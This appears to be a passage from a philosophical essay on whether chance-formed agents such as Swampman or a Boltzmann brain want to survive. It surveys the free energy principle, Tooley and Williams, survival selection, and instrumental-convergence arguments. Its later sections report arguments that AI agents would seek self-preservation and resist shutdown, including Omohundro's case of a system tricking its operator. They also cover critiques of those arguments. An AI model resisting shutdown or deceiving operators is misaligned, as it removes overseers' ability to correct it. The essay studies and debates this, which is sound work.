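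This tells us little about aims, as a marble in a bowl of syrup shows. Suppose the marble moves back at a speed equal to its distance x from the middle, while random knocks push it about. If the knocks have the right strength, the probability of finding it at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant. The slope of the surprisal at x is x, which is also the speed at which the marble moves back. We can therefore describe the marble as minimising its surprisal, but we worked out the surprisal from how the marble moves, so the description gives us no new reason to think that the marble has an aim.

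Friston then separates a thing's internal states from the external states. The boundary between them, called a Markov blanket, consists of sensory states, which the internal states do not affect, and active states, which the external states do not affect. Once we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones. But each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a range of more or less probable external states. We can therefore treat the average internal state as a belief about the external states. The thing then looks as if it were drawing conclusions about its surroundings and acting to stay in its usual states.

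Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle almost tautological, so Friston is not claiming to have discovered a surprising fact about boulders. The principle describes what things must do *if* they exist, whereas many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball.

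The mathematics has problems too. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that work on the principle used two different definitions of a Markov blanket, one based on which states directly influence the motion of which others and one based on which states are statistically independent. They proved that neither definition implies the other and gave a counterexample to a central step in the original argument. They concluded that describing such systems as making inferences was not sufficiently justified, though the general idea might still be worth pursuing.

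Friston and colleagues accepted some of these points but replied that the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions. This restriction may save the principle, but it then no longer covers everything that exists.

Even a flawless proof would not show that the boulder has an aim. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) accuse Friston and his followers of confusing a model with the thing it describes. Statisticians use Markov blankets to identify which variables in a model they can ignore. Treating a blanket as a real boundary, with something inside it that makes inferences, requires philosophical assumptions that the mathematics does not supply. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply that there is a continuum between the two uses. There may be, but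 we would still need a reason to place the boulder anywhere other than at the end where the blanket is only a statistical tool.

Friston himself distinguishes between kinds of systems. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) goes beyond the "as if" description for systems that have a model of their own future. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) attributes apparent agency to "strange" particles, which we can describe as inferring their own actions. These distinctions are much closer to the difference between the granite and the woman with the alarm.

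It is still unclear how predicting something could amount to wanting it. If an animal's only aim were to avoid surprises, it should find a dark room and stay there. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that this is a serious problem for theories that try to explain motivation by prediction alone. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, discuss the reply that the brain prioritizes some predictions over others. An animal that prioritized the prediction that it would be fed would leave the dark room when it got hungry. But then the prediction is like a desire because the animal prioritizes it, and a boulder does not prioritize anything.

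The principle also doesn't fit a Boltzmann brain well. It describes systems that keep returning to their usual states, and a brain that is already falling apart has no usual states to return to. The brain could be terrified of dying and still not count as seeking to persist under this principle.

### Wanting yourself to continue

If wanting to survive requires a creature to represent its own survival, we need to know what kind of representation is enough. The philosopher Michael Tooley gave a demanding answer. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argued that something has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. The main argument goes like this:

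1. To have a right to something, you must be a conscious being that is capable of wanting it.
2. The right to life is the right to continue as a subject of experiences.
3. To want something is to want a proposition to be true, and you cannot want this unless you have the concepts needed to understand the proposition.
4. So you cannot want to continue as a subject of experiences unless you have the concept of such a subject and believe that you are one.

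Tooley supported the second step with an imaginary case. In it, future technicians completely reprogram an adult's brain, giving it different apparent memories, beliefs and personality traits. The body stays alive, but Tooley thinks the technicians have destroyed someone and violated that person's right to life.

Tooley also considered a machine that looks for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low. If "desire" refers only to behaviour, the machine wants to recharge. Tooley thought that only conscious things could have rights, so he rejected this use of the word and required desires to have some connection with consciousness.

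We can apply the third step to an animal without settling whether it understands propositions, so the step is less strict than it may seem. An owl can want a vole without understanding any sentence about voles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there still seems to be a fact about what would satisfy the owl. That is presumably eating the vole soon, rather than merely possessing it. Similarly, the rat's desire is satisfied once it is away from the cat, even if it has run into a nest full of gas. We can therefore decide that the rat does not want to survive, as such.

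A creature can meet Tooley's requirement without constantly thinking about its future. Tooley accepted that killing someone can violate their right to life even if they are asleep, temporarily depressed or conditioned to want to die. Such a person would want to live if they were in a normal state, but they must already have the concepts that this wish requires.

Peter Singer defended a similar view in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He argued that a being that cannot see itself as existing over time cannot have a preference about its own future existence, so killing it does not frustrate such a preference.

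### What gives someone a reason to live

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from "categorical" desires, which are not. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to kill herself. She wants her dinner to be hot and her dentist to be gentle, but only if she is going to be alive, so these desires give her no reason to live. If she also wants to finish a novel or see her son grow up, that desire is categorical and can help her decide whether to go on living.

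The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek, in which a woman has taken a drug that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. She is bored with everything, refuses to take any more of the drug, and dies.

Williams's idea suggests that Tooley required too much. A small girl who wants to go to the beach on Saturday has a reason to be alive on Saturday, even if she has never thought about subjects of experience. But she has to think of *herself* as being at the beach. If she only wanted there to be children on the beach, other children could satisfy that desire without her. The woman's wish to see her son grow up likewise requires her to be alive, whereas if she only wanted him to be well fed, her survival would be just one means to that.

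Wanting to live for something is also different from fearing death. Swampman would have both, because Davidson presumably did. But a chance-formed mind that duplicated nobody might be terrified of dying with nothing to live for, or determined to finish a novel without ever having thought about death.

### Whom does Swampman want to survive?

Swampman believes he is Davidson, so when he thinks, "I don't want to die," he might be wishing for Davidson, who is already dead, to go on living.

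In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he did nothing about his own bag until he thought, "*I* am making a mess."

David Lewis built a theory around such cases in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis claimed that each god might still not know which of the two he was. He concluded that to have a belief about yourself is to take yourself to have a certain property. By the same reasoning, to want to survive is to want to be someone who survives, whoever you are.

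On Lewis's theory, Swampman wants himself to survive. He can want this even if he is wrong about his name or his past, because "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. He would also say that he wants Davidson to survive, which is a separate wish, though he does not notice that he has two.

We can separate the wishes by changing the story. Suppose the lightning spared Davidson, and a rescuer has time to pull only one of the two men out of the swamp. As long as Swampman thinks he is Davidson, "Save me" and "Save Davidson" seem to him the same request. If he learned the truth, he would probably still shout, "Save me." But he might hesitate, because much of what he wants to live for depends on the life he thought was his. Saving Davidson would satisfy a wish for Davidson's wife to have her husband back, but if Swampman wants to grow old with her himself, the rescuer would have to save Swampman.

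A Boltzmann brain that thinks, "Let me live," is also thinking about itself, whoever it seems to remember being.

### Three chance-formed agents compared

The table applies these tests to Swampman, to a Boltzmann brain that duplicates a frightened person for a few seconds, and to a BFF replicator. Its answers assume that a mental state can be about something without having a history. Anyone who thinks a history is necessary would deny that Swampman or the Boltzmann brain wants to live when it first appears.

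| Test | Swampman | Boltzmann brain | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would do what it believes would keep it alive (Stalnaker) | Yes | Yes, if a disposition counts when there is no body to carry it out | No |
| Is pleased or distressed by its prospects (Strawson) | Yes | Yes, for a few seconds | No |
| Treats the prospect of survival as a reward (Schroeder) | Yes | It has the wiring but may not have time to learn | No |
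| Thinks of itself as having a future (Tooley, Singer) | Yes | Yes, though it is wrong about the future | No |
| Wants things that give it a reason to live (Williams) | Yes | Yes, though many of them involve people who do not exist | No |

The replicator fails the first test because it has no beliefs. The simplest theory of desire, which implies that the woman wants to stutter, might also imply that the replicator wants there to be copies of itself. But this would not be a wish to go on existing, since a man may want grandchildren without caring how long he lives.

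### What is lost when each of them ends

Tooley's requirement concerns the concepts a being has, not where they came from. If Swampman has the concept of himself as a continuing subject, he meets the requirement from his first minute. Tooley was also inclined to think that meeting it is enough for a right to life. On that view, killing Swampman would be as serious a wrong as killing Davidson. Singer would add that killing Swampman would frustrate his preference for going on living and his plans for the future.

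The Boltzmann brain would have the same right, but on Tooley's account this only means that others have a duty not to prevent it from continuing. It falls apart by itself, so nobody violates that duty. Someone who destroyed it a second early would deprive it of a second that it wanted. Deleting a replicator frustrates no wish, so neither Tooley nor Singer would think that it wrongs the replicator.

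These judgements seem reasonable, but most people reject another consequence of Tooley's requirement. Newborn babies do not think of themselves as continuing subjects, so Tooley concluded that they have no right to life. A man who was a tree a minute ago would then have a right that a week-old baby lacks. Tooley took a similar view of newborn kittens. He thought it would be seriously wrong to torture one for an hour but not to kill one. *Beyond infanticide* argues that accounts like this also fail to prohibit acts that people would find considerably worse than infanticide.

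Singer thought the death of such an animal could still be a loss, since a happy one would miss the pleasures it would have had. But he argued that killing one painlessly might be acceptable if another, equally happy animal took its place.

Many philosophers instead ground moral status in sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They can say that if the kitten would have had fifteen years of play and warm places to sleep, its death deprives it of something important, whether or not it could look forward to those years. The same would be true of a kitten made by lightning. On this view, creating a replacement does not compensate the kitten that died. The Boltzmann brain, by contrast, may want many years of life but has only seconds to lose, though its fear during those seconds would still matter.

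The two sides disagree about whether you can have a claim to something you are not yet able to want. Tooley discussed a young child who inherits an estate before he can understand what an estate is. He thought the child does not yet have a right to it but will have one when he is older. This is sensible for an estate, which someone can look after in the meantime, but less convincing for a life, because a baby who is killed will never be older. Tooley could consistently accept that killing the baby violates no right, but it seems more plausible that the baby has lost something whose value did not depend on its being able to want it.

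If Millikan were right about Swampman, the disagreement would make a great difference to how he should be treated. He would have no concepts, including a concept of himself, so on Tooley's view he would have no right to life, even if he begged for his life in fluent English. If moral status depends on sentience instead, the only question would be whether he can suffer or enjoy things. If he can, killing him for meat would be a serious matter even if he had never had a belief or a desire.

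## Must something enforce a preference for survival?

If Swampman wants to live, it is because he is a copy of a man who did. A chance-formed agent that copied nobody might want to live, want to die or not care. The animals we know that try to stay alive all descend from animals that succeeded, which can make it seem that an agent would not care unless something made it care. An enforcing mechanism is anything that makes agents act to survive or removes those that do not. The main candidates are natural selection, reasoning from other goals, and pressure to have consistent preferences. Each might give an agent a preference for survival, make an existing preference more common, or only make it easier to see.

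### What is left after fifty dangers

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins treated Darwin's survival of the fittest as a special case of the survival of the stable. Rocks and mountains are common partly because they last long enough for us to come across them, even though they do not reproduce.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has applied the same idea to living things. If some survive better than others, whatever helps them survive will become more common among those left, even if none of them reproduces or competes. Doolittle wanted to defend the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that there is only one biosphere, so it cannot have evolved by out-reproducing rivals. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call Doolittle's process "selection by survival".

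Suppose lightning makes 1,000 agents that cannot reproduce. By luck, 100 of them avoid hazards, and each of these has a 99% chance of surviving any given period. The other 900 do not avoid hazards, and each has a 90% chance. The table shows how many we should expect to be left.

| Periods | Hazard-avoiders left | Others left | Share that avoid hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 | 314 | 22% |
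| 25 | 78 | 65 | 55% |
| 50 | 61 | 5 | 93% |

After 50 periods, the share of hazard-avoiders has risen only because the other agents died faster. No agent has changed, and there are fewer hazard-avoiders than at the start. Someone who arrived at this point might wrongly conclude that chance-formed agents nearly always look after themselves, or that they had learned to do so in the swamp.

Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, argues that we can extend the notion of natural selection to cases like this, using an equation that George Price devised for evolution in general. If z is a trait and w is an agent's chance of surviving a period, the average of z changes by

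Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average chance of survival. The first term measures how far the trait and survival go together, and the second measures how far individual agents change. Let z be 1 for hazard-avoiders and 0 for the rest. In the first period, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.90), or 0.0081, and w̄ is 0.909. The first term is therefore about 0.009, and the share of hazard-avoiders rises from 10% to 10.9%. The second term is zero.

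Selection by survival therefore cannot give a preference to an agent that lacks it. If none of the 1,000 had avoided hazards, about five would still have been alive after 50 periods, by luck. The lightning explains why the first hazard-avoider is cautious, and selection is needed only to explain why most of the survivors are.

The process favours agents that last, however they manage it. Suppose the lightning had also made 20 agents with thick shells, which avoid nothing but have a 99.9% chance of surviving each period. After 500 periods, we should expect about 12 of these to be left and fewer than one of the hazard-avoiders. Since a wish to live affects which agents are left only if it changes what they do, a hazard-avoider that jumps away from danger by reflex does as well as one that thinks about its future and wants to go on existing.

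### Copies and replacements

Without reproduction, even the hazard-avoiders will eventually die out, probably within 1,000 periods. If they can copy themselves, their numbers can grow, and selection can do more than change proportions.

Selection can also help produce preferences that have several parts. Suppose an agent needs one lucky change to notice danger and another to care about its own future, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting both at once is 1 in a million. But if noticing danger is useful by itself, agents with the first change may multiply until there are 1,000 of them, which gives a 63% chance that at least one will have the second change too. The second change is still an accident, but selection has made it likely. This is presumably part of why elaborate wishes to live are common among animals, even though they would be very rare among things made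 by lightning.

Arthur and Wilkinson distinguish selection by survival from "sequential selection", in which a single system keeps changing until it reaches a state that lasts. For example, suppose a swamp holds one agent at a time, and whenever that agent dies, lightning makes another, which has a 10% chance of being a hazard-avoider. Hazard-avoiders last 100 periods on average, and the others last 10. On average, ten agents include one hazard-avoider, which lasts 100 periods, and nine others, which last 90 in total. A visitor at a random time would therefore have about a 53% chance of finding a hazard-avoider, although the chance of lightning making one stays at 10%.

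The agents we find will tend to be the ones that last, so we should be careful about inferring from them what chance usually produces.

### Staying alive to do something else

A creature that does not care about survival for its own sake may still have a reason to survive. Suppose lightning makes a creature whose only wish is to build a tower of stones. At first, it does not know that it can die. Then it nearly drowns, and realises that if it had drowned, there would have been no tower. From then on, it avoids deep water. The creature has gained a new preference by reasoning, without any selection.

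The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about artificial intelligence. They argued that survival is useful for almost any goal, so we should expect an intelligent agent to want to survive even if we know nothing about its other goals. Bostrom called goals like this "convergent" because agents with very different aims would arrive at them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* gives self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious example: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

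Agents might go to great lengths to pursue a goal like this. Omohundro (2008) imagined a system that could improve itself by changing its own code but was not allowed to. He thought it would try to get around the restriction if the payoff was great enough, even by tricking a human operator.

However, not every goal makes survival useful. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. One natural view is that something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. A creature that wants the tide to come in would then have no reason to survive, since the tide will come in anyway. Other goals give only a temporary reason to survive. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has a reason to stay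 alive only until you have the milk.

Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will probably pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him do many things he wants to do, but he is not trying to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. The tower-builder might likewise risk drowning to fetch a perfect stone, because it values its survival only as much as it values building the rest of the tower.

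### Why most goals favour staying alive

In the simplest version of the argument, a creature can bring about any one of k outcomes if it stays alive, but death leads to only one. Suppose that the values it places on these k + 1 outcomes are random, independent of one another and drawn from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it values most, so there is a probability of 1/(k + 1) that it values death most. It therefore prefers to stay alive with probability

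k/(k + 1)

This is 1/2 if k is 1, 3/4 if k is 3 and 99/100 if k is 99. The creature has many more chances of finding something it wants if it is alive, so it can prefer survival without liking being alive.

The result depends on three assumptions. The creature must be able to plan, so that it can pick the best of the k outcomes. If it had to take whichever outcome came along, staying alive would be a lottery, and it would be as likely to prefer death to the lottery as the reverse, however large k was. It must also live long enough to bring its chosen outcome about. Finally, it must care about outcomes, unlike a creature that simply turns left at every fork.

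The argument also depends on the values being independent. A creature in constant pain might hate every outcome in which it was still conscious. Having 99 things it could do would then matter little more than having one, because whatever made one of them bad would make them all bad.

Death might also lead to more than one outcome. The tower-builder might care what happens to the tower after its own death, and the way it dies might affect this. If it could choose among m outcomes by dying in different ways, the probability that it would prefer to stay alive would be k/(k + m).

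### Rearranging the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that does not require the values to be random. Suppose that a creature can live and build a tower, live and dig a hole, or die, and that it gives these outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so the other four favour staying alive. The count is the same for any three different numbers, so we can make it without knowing how the creature got its values.

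Their theorem applies this kind of counting to agents that move between states over time. Each state gives the agent a reward, and the agent chooses the path with the highest total. A number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. In one example, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two places or go back and forth between them. The left-hand room is similar, but the agent cannot stay in one of its places, so everything it could do in the left-hand room has a counterpart in the right-hand one. Being shut down is like staying in one place forever, which the agent can also do in either room.

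Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of options contains a copy of another in this way, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. More rearrangements therefore favour the right-hand room than the left-hand one, and the fewest favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues also measure the value of the extra options. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step, whereas one that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3.

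Thorstad objects that the theorem is little help in predicting what any particular agent will do. An agent that values shutting down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. To predict that agents will resist shutdown, we would have to assume that they could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he denies that he could easily have had the opposite preference. He expects the same to be true of a capable AI system with reasonably good training.

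This reply works well for a person or a trained system, because upbringing or training connects their values to what those values are about. But a creature that formed by chance and wasn't a copy of anyone had neither, so it might have valued towers more than holes by luck. The argument therefore applies better to this creature than to the AI systems people designed it for.

Even so, we cannot assume that every rearrangement is equally likely. A chance-formed creature's values would depend on the mechanisms that happened to form, and simple mechanisms are far more likely to arise than complicated ones, as the short replicators in the digital soups suggest. A mechanism that made a creature move towards light would need far fewer parts than one that ranked a thousand distant outcomes. Most chance-formed creatures with any aims would therefore probably have aims too simple for the counting argument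 to apply.

Thorstad's other objection is about how we count outcomes. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. He calls this network Dreamland. If it is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it, and so favour something very much like being switched off. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, we can no longer rely on the number of states, and we also have to ask whether the tower-builder regards all its possible towers as much the same.

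In the simple formula, k should be the number of outcomes that matter differently to the creature, so we cannot know k without knowing something about what the creature wants.

### What random desires favour

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He gives every way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her. Each number is drawn independently around the same average, and is as likely to be above it as below it. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

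With only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one keeps her alive and the other kills her. With more options, or with a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

First, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible results, so it is less often very good or very bad than the value of a single result. This can count against survival. Suppose Sia can either live in one of two ways, each with four equally likely results, or die, which has one certain result. If the values follow a normal distribution, death is her best option about 40% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each way of living also had one certain result.

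She is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose the first prize. She keeps her desires in two of these three possible results. If each result is equally likely to be the best, she will keep them two times out of three.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue it rationally, because it no longer has that goal. If the tower-builder lost interest in towers, it would not be making a mistake when it stopped building. But it would be making a mistake if it carelessly walked into deep water while it still wanted the tower. A goal can therefore give an agent a reason to stay alive without giving it a reason to keep the goal, and an agent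 that loses the goal may also lose that reason to stay alive.

The third bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day, she will probably wait, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones. The same simple formula applies here, with waiting in place of staying alive.

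Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of being killed. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds in total. She can plan to play any number of rounds from zero to five. If she is equally likely to adopt each of these six plans, there is a five-in-six chance that she will play at least one round. Playing all five would kill her about 60% of the time.

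The example proves Gallow's point, but it is unusual because the only way to get more choices in it is to risk death. More often, death ends a creature's choices. A creature that could do many things tomorrow will usually keep more options open by not jumping off a cliff today, so in ordinary surroundings the third bias will tend to favour survival.

Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised a related objection. The paper's result about pairs applies to complete plans. Suppose that 99 plans begin with breakfast and one begins with jumping off a cliff. Any single breakfast plan is as likely to be worse than the jump as better. But if each of the 100 plans is equally likely to be the best, the best one will begin with breakfast 99 times out of 100. So the result about pairs is compatible with a strong tendency to do things that are useful for many purposes.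 Gallow replied that more plans would begin with such actions, but that those plans might also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in this example.

He concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. That seems too harsh about survival, at least for a creature that can plan and has plenty of time and many options. But he is right that we cannot work out how strongly it would prefer to survive without knowing its situation.

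### A mind with no time

None of this gives a Boltzmann brain anything to gain by surviving. If it has no body and will fall apart within a second, it can't bring anything about. Its only alternative to not existing is one more moment of existence, so k is at most 1 and the formula gives a probability of 1/2. Similarly, in the model that Turner and colleagues use, the right-hand room loses its advantage over the left-hand one when γ is zero, so the agent cares only about the next step. With random rewards, the two rooms are then equally likely to be better.

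The brain might not know this. If it seemed to remember a half-finished novel, it might think, "I have to live, or the book will never be finished." It would then have a real preference for survival as a means to finishing the book, because such a preference depends on what the brain believes, even if the belief is false. But there is no book, and another second would be too short to write one. If the brain would gain anything by lasting a little longer, it would be the experience itself.

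Selection makes no difference to Boltzmann brains either. A brain that wants to live falls apart as quickly as an indifferent one, so chance alone determines the proportion that want to live.

### Going round in circles

The argument about reasoning assumes that a creature can rank outcomes from best to worst, but a creature that formed by chance might not be able to. For example, if it prefers living in the swamp to living in the town, living in the town to dying, and dying to living in the swamp, then there is no outcome it wants most.

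Philosophers and economists often argue that preferences like these are irrational because someone could exploit them. The creature cannot come back from the dead, so the exploiter would have to use contracts for what will happen to it next year. The scheme would go like this:

1. The creature starts with a contract for living in the town. It pays a coin to exchange this for a contract for living in the swamp.
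2. It pays another coin to exchange the swamp contract for one that says it will die.
3. It pays a third coin to exchange the contract for death for one for living in the town.

It now has the contract it started with and three fewer coins. If it had 30 coins, the exploiter could take them all in ten rounds.

If a coin toss settled a creature's preference between each pair of options, its preferences among three options would be circular a quarter of the time. With ten options, there are 45 pairs, and only about one set of preferences in ten million would have no circles. So if chance settled each preference separately, almost every chance-formed creature with more than a few options would be open to exploitation. But a creature's preferences will all be consistent if they come from a mechanism that gives each option a single value.

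Circular preferences do no harm unless something exploits them. A creature alone in a swamp could keep them all its life, because nobody would offer it the contracts in the right order. Its surroundings could occasionally make them harmful too. If it preferred each of three bushes to the one before, going round in a circle, it might walk between them until it was exhausted. But the bushes would have to be close enough together, and the creature might stop when it got tired. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as maximising anything, and he refers to work by the philosopher Adam Bales on whether the threat of exploitation would make them do so.

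Suppose that the creature does meet an exploiter, and that it learns its lesson. It has to reverse one of its three preferences, and the result depends on which one:

- If it reverses its preference for death over the swamp, death comes last.
- If it reverses its preference for the swamp over the town, death comes second.
- If it reverses its preference for the town over death, death comes first.

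The need to be consistent therefore gives an agent no reason to want to live. Someone who always prefers death is as safe from this kind of exploitation as someone who always prefers life. Consistency does make a preference easier to see, because a creature that consistently ranks death last will avoid it whatever order its choices come in. A creature with circular preferences might avoid death one day and pay to die the next.

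### Does wanting to live depend on how a system was made?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people expect intelligence to come with a wish to survive only because every intelligence they knew of had evolved. He bases this on the principle that "what selects determines what survives; what survives determines what exists". In evolution, an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so staying alive comes before everything else. AI developers instead select for performance on tasks such as predicting text or answering questions. They adjust a system's parameters to improve that performance, and they do not measure its survival.

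Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. People select them for being useful or pleasant, and as a result they often do worse in the wild. He thinks that training, by default, produces a system that applies its intelligence when asked. For example, someone could train a system to win a game without training it to want to play.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live, so they can behave like them when the context prompts it. Training by trial and error, or commercial pressure, might also lead systems to protect themselves. But he thinks these tendencies result from particular choices, which developers can change, and don't underlie everything else the system does.

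Drexler's principle implies that we should not expect agents formed by chance to want to live, because no process selected them for anything. This is reasonable as a claim about what is usual. But Swampman's brain is a copy of one that evolution shaped, so this expectation does not apply to him unless wants require a history.

The argument from other goals also challenges Drexler's view, because it does not depend on how an agent came about. The tower-builder avoids deep water although nothing selected it for survival. Drexler replies that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that really act on final goals, and that many people forget this condition. He is right about the condition, so the disagreement is about how often capable systems will meet it.

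*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* defends the view that systems able to finish long tasks will often want things. Long tasks usually run into problems that nobody foresaw, so a system has to keep finding actions that lead towards the result, and this is much of what we mean by wanting something. Being switched off halfway through would be one more problem to get around. One might object that a person can work out a plan without wanting to carry it out. One commenter on the essay answers that this only shows you can do a task without wanting that particular thing, not that you can do it without wanting anything at all.

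The reply seems stronger when the task is only to produce a plan, and the answer when the task is to carry one out. Suppose lightning makes two creatures. One answers questions about how to build dams and does nothing between questions. The other spends a month building a dam and repairs it whenever the river breaks through. The first has no obvious reason to care whether it exists tomorrow, but the second does if it can understand that the dam won't get built without it.

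The dam-builder's reason for living would still be different from most people's. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry contrasts the drives evolved creatures have in every context with the narrow, context-dependent goals of digital systems. The contrast is useful even if some digital systems don't fit it. A woman who has just finished the novel she was living for will still jump out of the way of a car, whereas the dam-builder would have no reason to move once it had finished its dam, if it wanted nothing else.
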